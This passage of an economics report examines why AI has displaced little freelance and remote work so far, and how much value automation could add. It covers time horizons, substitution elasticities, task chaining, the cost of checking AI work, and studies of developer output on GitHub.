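Small contracts seem to have declined most. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that Upwork's managers saw AI hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Small contracts are usually short, so this could reflect a limit on how long AI can stay on task. But the median project in the Remote Labor Index cost only $200, and AI fails at most of the projects in that index. Clients have probably stopped buying small writing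 and translation jobs because AI can do them, while a logo animation at the same price still needs a person.

Freelance projects that involve AI tend to be larger. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, compares job postings that mention AI with others of the same type and month. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for the AI-related postings, and freelancers hired on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). People may be keeping the long projects while AI does the short ones. But clients who want AI built into their business may also have bigger projects, and the study reports associations, not causes.

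AI can also move tasks between people without completely automating any of them. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 ChatGPT messages and found that 16.8% of the work-related ones were about tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson who explores customer data with ChatGPT may leave an analyst with less to do, even though the AI never did the analyst's task alone.

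The wider job market shows no collapse in remote work. Remote job postings rose 33% in the third quarter of 2026, mostly for experienced workers, according to Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026). US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). But companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of the year, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That count depends on the reasons companies choose to give.

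### Slow adoption, missing abilities or a wrong horizon

Employers may be slow to hand over work that AI can already do. This is plausible for the text-based tasks in GDPval, where AI matched or beat professionals most of the time by early 2026 while employment hardly changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, but asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller change than reorganising a department so that nobody has to do the task. Slow adoption can't explain the results of the Remote Labor Index or Epoch AI's trial, where people gave AI the whole task and its work wasn't good enough.

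Missing abilities other than coherence better explain those failures. *Sequential Coherence* lists memory, context, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), learning on the job and cooperation as possible bottlenecks of equal or greater importance. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for visual work and the use of ordinary software, then for context. Judgement belongs on the list too, given how poorly models did when METR asked them to design tests. Some of these abilities overlap with coherence. For example, an AI that can't remember what a client said last month will also lose track of a long project.

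The 16-hour horizon might be wrong. It would have to be about three hours for the share of projects that fit within it to equal the July 2026 score. That would be an error of more than a factor of five, well above the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in human times. The horizon for visual computer use is at most a fortieth as long, or 24 minutes, but fewer than 1% of the projects would fit within that, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. No single horizon fits both the total and the flat success rates, so the mistake is probably applying a horizon to this work at all.

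Missing abilities are therefore the best explanation for failed projects, and slow adoption probably explains much of the gap between what AI can do in text and what has happened to jobs. But controlled tests still show that coherence is a limit in long software projects, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

New results from the Remote Labor Index could show whether project length matters. When the horizon grows from 16 to 40 hours, it will cover about 54 more of the index's 240 projects. If trouble staying coherent was holding AI back, newer models should improve mainly on those projects. Something else was holding it back if they improve about equally on four-hour and forty-hour projects.

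An experiment could go further by giving the same agent several versions of each project. In one version, a person would check and correct each stage before the agent continued. In another, the agent would get the client's past messages and examples of work the client liked. In a third, a skilled person would operate the design software for the agent. A large gain from the checked stages would suggest that the agent was limited by coherence, as long as it could complete each stage when starting from correct work. Gains from the second and third versions would suggest that it was limited by missing context and computer use, respectively.

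To test for slow adoption, researchers would need to follow tasks where clients already accept nearly all of the AI's work. If people still do most of those tasks two years later, the AI's ability isn't the obstacle. A quicker test would compare firms that use the same model. If some have stopped paying people for a task and similar firms haven't, something about the firms explains the difference.

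To check the horizon, researchers would have to apply METR's method to ordinary office work, timing experienced staff on their own tasks and having clients judge the results. If the AI's success rate fell steeply as tasks got longer, crossing 50% at, say, two hours, the calculation would work but need a much shorter horizon. If the success rate barely changed with task length, this work would have no useful horizon to measure.

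## From a share of tasks to economic value

The hackathon team valued the work that AI might take over at $3.72 trillion. This is what employers would save if AI did 80% of the work in the five occupation groups with the most remote tasks, for free and without anyone checking it. Including plausible costs for attempts and checks cuts the saving by about half. The effect on the whole economy could be much smaller or much larger, depending on how much the automated work depends on work that people still do.

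### The $3.72 trillion

The team doesn't show its arithmetic, but the $3.72 trillion is presumably 80% of total pay in the five groups, which would make that total $4.65 trillion. The team calls its figure a simplification, and some of the assumptions behind it make a large difference.

The estimate assumes that every task is worth the same. In the lognormal example, the 80% of tasks that take eight hours or less may fill as little as 37% of working time, and 37% of the pay is $1.72 trillion. The team also applied the 80% to architecture and engineering, where it had found that fewer tasks could be done in a day. The 80% refers only to remote tasks, while the pay probably covers in-person tasks too. If a quarter of the pay were for in-person work, the estimate based on 80% would fall to $2.79 trillion.

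The team also valued the work at today's wages. If AI can write a market report for a few dollars, competition will push the price of a report below a week of an analyst's wages. Customers gain from the lower price, but they may order many more reports or hardly any more. Saving on wages raises the economy's output only if displaced workers do something else useful or employers use AI to get more done.

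### How much the economy could grow

In the 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that labelled 34% of tasks remote, Matthew Barnett also estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all remote work. The estimate depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity of 4 means that if remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, employers increase the ratio of remote to in-person work by 4%.

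When the elasticity is below 1, work that gets cheaper becomes a smaller share of the economy. This happened to farming, which is now 1–2% of US GDP. When the elasticity is above 1, the cheaper work becomes a larger share, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

Barnett used a standard production function. With today's output set to 1, it is

output = (0.34 × *R*^*ρ* + 0.66 × *N*^*ρ*)^(1 ÷ *ρ*)

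Here *R* and *N* are the amounts of remote and in-person work relative to today, and *ρ* is 1 − 1 ÷ *σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity. AI multiplies *R* by 100 to 1,000. Half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person work, which raises *N* from 1 to about 1.26.

With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and a thousandfold increase in remote work gives 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 ÷ 1.26), or about 1.9. With an elasticity of 10, *ρ* is 0.9 and the result is much larger.

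| Elasticity | Output with 100 times as much remote work | Output with 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 10 | 31 times today's | about 300 times today's |

In the first row, adding ten times as many AI workers achieves almost nothing because the economy has run short of in-person work. Barnett summarizes the two cases as GDP doubling and GDP growing more than tenfold, and thinks the second is more likely. Over a decade, these would mean annual growth of more than 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

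The main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled labour replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, but the review suggests a true value of about 4 after allowing for journals' preference for lower estimates. The value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes for each other because other goods can't satisfy hunger.

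A published reply objects that an elasticity measured in today's economy is a poor guide to an economy with a thousand times as much remote work. Its example is an economy of accountants and bricklayers, where both trades need some remote and some in-person work. Customers switch easily between the two trades, but within each firm one kind of work can hardly replace the other. When remote work becomes cheap, the economy at first grows quickly because customers shift to accounting. Once they have shifted, the accountants' own need for in-person work limits further growth. In one version, the elasticity starts above 10 and remote work starts at 34% of the economy, much as in Barnett's optimistic case, but output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level.

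This shows that a bottleneck is possible, but not that it is likely. In another version of the same model, output grows fiftyfold. But the reply also weakens the pandemic evidence. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, and government spending supported output during the shift. An elasticity of 0.5 is also not a safe minimum, since some studies of how industries use one another's products find elasticities close to zero. At an elasticity of zero, Barnett's formula would give growth of only 26%, all of it from the displaced workers who found in-person jobs.

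In Barnett's scenario, AI also automates every remote task. If an AI system had an eight-hour horizon, people would still have to do the longer tasks, so the bottleneck could easily be within the remote jobs themselves.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the individual tasks, so doing one task badly lowers the quality of the whole result. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others.

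Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, the output is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If AI does one task as well as the worker did, the worker can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the others, and the output is worth about 38. AI now does a quarter of the job, but output has more than doubled and the worker's time is worth more than before.

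Suppose the AI is only half as good, with a quality of 1. Giving it one task still raises the value to 19. Giving it a second task lowers the value back to 16, even though it is equally good at both, because once the AI does the first task, the worker has enough time to do the second one well. The example generously assumes that quality keeps rising with time, but it illustrates why an employer can't decide about each task separately. The coherence-limited share adds up exposed tasks, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of this kind will overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks depend on one another.

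Some tasks are worth automating only as a group. One reason, according to *Workflows and Automation*, is that people learn from doing related tasks. An economics teacher who stops marking problem sets may no longer know what the class has misunderstood, so teachers may keep marking even if AI can do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more.

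Another reason is the cost of checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give AI several neighbouring steps as one chain and have a person check only the final result. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist might read only the report. If *c* is the time it takes to give the instructions and check the last step, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the AI's chances of getting each step right, the expected time is

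*c* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … )

because the firm repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

It can then make sense to give AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose the data scientist can fetch the data in 15 minutes. Having AI fetch it would take 22 minutes on average, with a 20-minute check and a 90% success rate, so the data scientist should do it. But suppose AI already drafts the report, also with a 90% success rate, and the report takes an hour to check. Having AI fetch the data too raises the expected time from 67 minutes to 74. Those seven extra minutes are less than the 15 the data scientist would spend, so AI should fetch the data.

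The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes five minutes to do by hand or one minute to check if AI does it. AI always succeeds at five of them (the easy ones) and usually fails at the other five, so a person does those by hand. If the easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own check and the job takes 30 minutes. If the easy steps come together, one check covers all five and the job takes 26 minutes. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's background reading, slides and examples form a block that AI can prepare in one go, while a tutor does the same things in between the student's questions.

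Longer chains can make the gains from better AI very uneven. In the paper's example, a job has two steps, one of which needs a specialist and is hard for AI. Raising the AI's success rate on a task of standard difficulty from 25% to 77% lowers the job's cost from 18 to about 12.5. Raising it from 77% to 90% lowers the cost to about 4, because AI can now do both steps in one chain and the firm no longer needs the specialist. The cost never jumps, but it starts falling much faster once the longer chain becomes worthwhile. A longer time horizon should have this effect too, since it raises the chance that a long chain succeeds.

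Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in O*NET. They had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in order and used data on Claude conversations to mark the tasks that people do with AI. These tasks were next to each other more often than in a thousand random reorderings. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was. The difference was about five points when they compared similar tasks in different occupations. These results fit the theory, but they could also arise because neighbouring tasks tend to be alike. Someone who uses Claude for one piece of writing will probably use it for the next, even if each piece gets its own check.

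### What attempts and checks cost

Long tasks cost more per hour of work when AI does them, because more attempts fail. With a constant failure rate, an AI with a 50% horizon of *h* hours needs 2^(*t* ÷ *h*) attempts on average to complete a task of *t* hours, assuming that each new attempt has the same chance. If an attempt and its check cost a fraction *k* of what a person would cost, then

expected cost of a success = *k* × (cost of a person) × 2^(*t* ÷ *h*)

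Suppose the person earns $60 an hour, the AI costs $6 for each hour that the task would take a person, and checking takes a fifth of that time, which costs $12. An attempt then costs $18 per hour of work, so *k* is 0.3. The table shows the costs for an AI with an eight-hour horizon.

| Task length | Person | AI, repeated until it succeeds | One AI attempt, then a person if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
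| 1 hour | $60 | $20 | $23 |
| 4 hours | $240 | $102 | $142 |
| 8 hours | $480 | $288 | $384 |
| 16 hours | $960 | $1,152 | $1,008 |
| 40 hours | $2,400 | $23,040 | $3,045 |

No employer would spend $23,040 on a $2,400 task, so the last column is more realistic for long tasks. Both ways of using AI break even at the same task length, which is just under 14 hours here. In general, AI is worth trying if its chance of success is greater than *k*. This rule holds for any success curve, and it gives an economic basis for choosing a success rate. The 50% horizon is the right cutoff when an attempt and its check cost 50% as much as a person, and the 80% horizon when they cost 80% as much.

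Even if the AI were free, the break-even point would rise only from 14 hours to less than 19, because checking makes up two thirds of the cost. Doubling the horizon would raise it to 28 hours. If checking took half as long as doing the work, the break-even point would be about six hours, which is below the AI's horizon. This favours software, where automatic tests do much of the checking, over work that a person has to read closely.

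These costs reduce the $3.72 trillion to about $1.9 trillion if task lengths follow the lognormal example, pay is spread evenly over the tasks, and employers hand the tasks AI fails to a person. Employers would then try AI on about 90% of tasks but save only about 41% of the $4.65 trillion. Even that figure assumes the checks catch every mistake.

### When partial automation is cheaper

A 40-hour task is too expensive to give this AI in one piece, but a firm could divide it. If each piece takes an hour to check, whatever its length, the cost is lowest when pieces are about seven hours long, because shorter pieces require more checks and longer ones lead to more failed attempts. The work then costs about $27 an hour instead of $60. With a 16-hour horizon, the best length is 11 hours and the cost is about $18 an hour. In both cases the AI does the work, but a person still has to divide it up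 and check it.

Firms may also stop short of full automation because the last few points of accuracy are expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that pays to train an AI system for a task and has its staff do whatever the system can't handle. More data and larger models improve accuracy, but each improvement costs more than the one before.

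For example, suppose paying people to do a task costs $200,000 a year, and a system that fails on 10% of cases costs $10,000. Suppose also that each halving of the failure rate doubles the system's cost.

| Cases left to people | Cost of the system | Cost of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
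| 1.25% | $80,000 | $2,500 | $82,500 |

The cheapest choice is to leave about 7% of cases to people. If a hundred such firms shared the cost of one system, the cheapest share to leave to people would be about 0.7%.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks from O*NET, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. For firms that build their own systems, automation was worth the cost for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. The figure was much higher when the whole economy shared one system. Language models are closer to that case, since one company trains a model that millions of people use, so 11% is probably too low for them. But each firm still has to connect the model to its own records and check the results, and it can't share those costs as easily.

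### What has happened to output

Software is the best place to look for real effects, because AI is strongest there and much of the work leaves public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

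| Tool | Lines of code | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +20% |

Adding agents that work alone brings the combined increase to about 180% for commits (saved code changes), 50% for the number of projects a developer works on, and 30% for releases. Releases increase much less than commits; before a release, somebody still has to review the changes and decide whether the program is ready.

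Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which is well below Barnett's pessimistic value. When the elasticity *σ* is below 1, even an unlimited amount of free code can multiply output at the next stage by at most

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ* ÷ (*σ* − 1))

where *θ* measures how much each stage depends on the output of the one before. With their estimate of 0.75 for *θ*, the limit is 1.59, or a 59% increase. The gain shrinks again at every later stage, and by the time it reaches releases it is only about 9%. Agents have done better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The bottleneck could therefore move as AI takes over more of the process.

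The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people may start using a new tool when they are about to do more work anyway. To test for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found 23% more commits after adoption. This is far less than the 109% for agents, although some of the AI effect may also come from when developers chose to adopt. The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits because most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption and so dropped out of the comparison. The agent data also end in December 2025, when the best time horizon was about five hours, so they can't show the effect of the much longer horizons of late 2026.

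When more software is made, people don't necessarily use more of it. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces in the study, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

Effects on the whole economy are harder to detect, because many things besides AI change productivity. But even Barnett's pessimistic case, spread over a decade, would be noticeable. It would require the economy to grow by more than 7% a year, whereas US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year over the long run.

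A saving of $1.9 trillion would be about 6% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. If it arrived within one year and the people it freed moved to equally productive work, it would be easy to see in economic statistics. Spread over five years, it would add a little over one percentage point a year to growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity growth.
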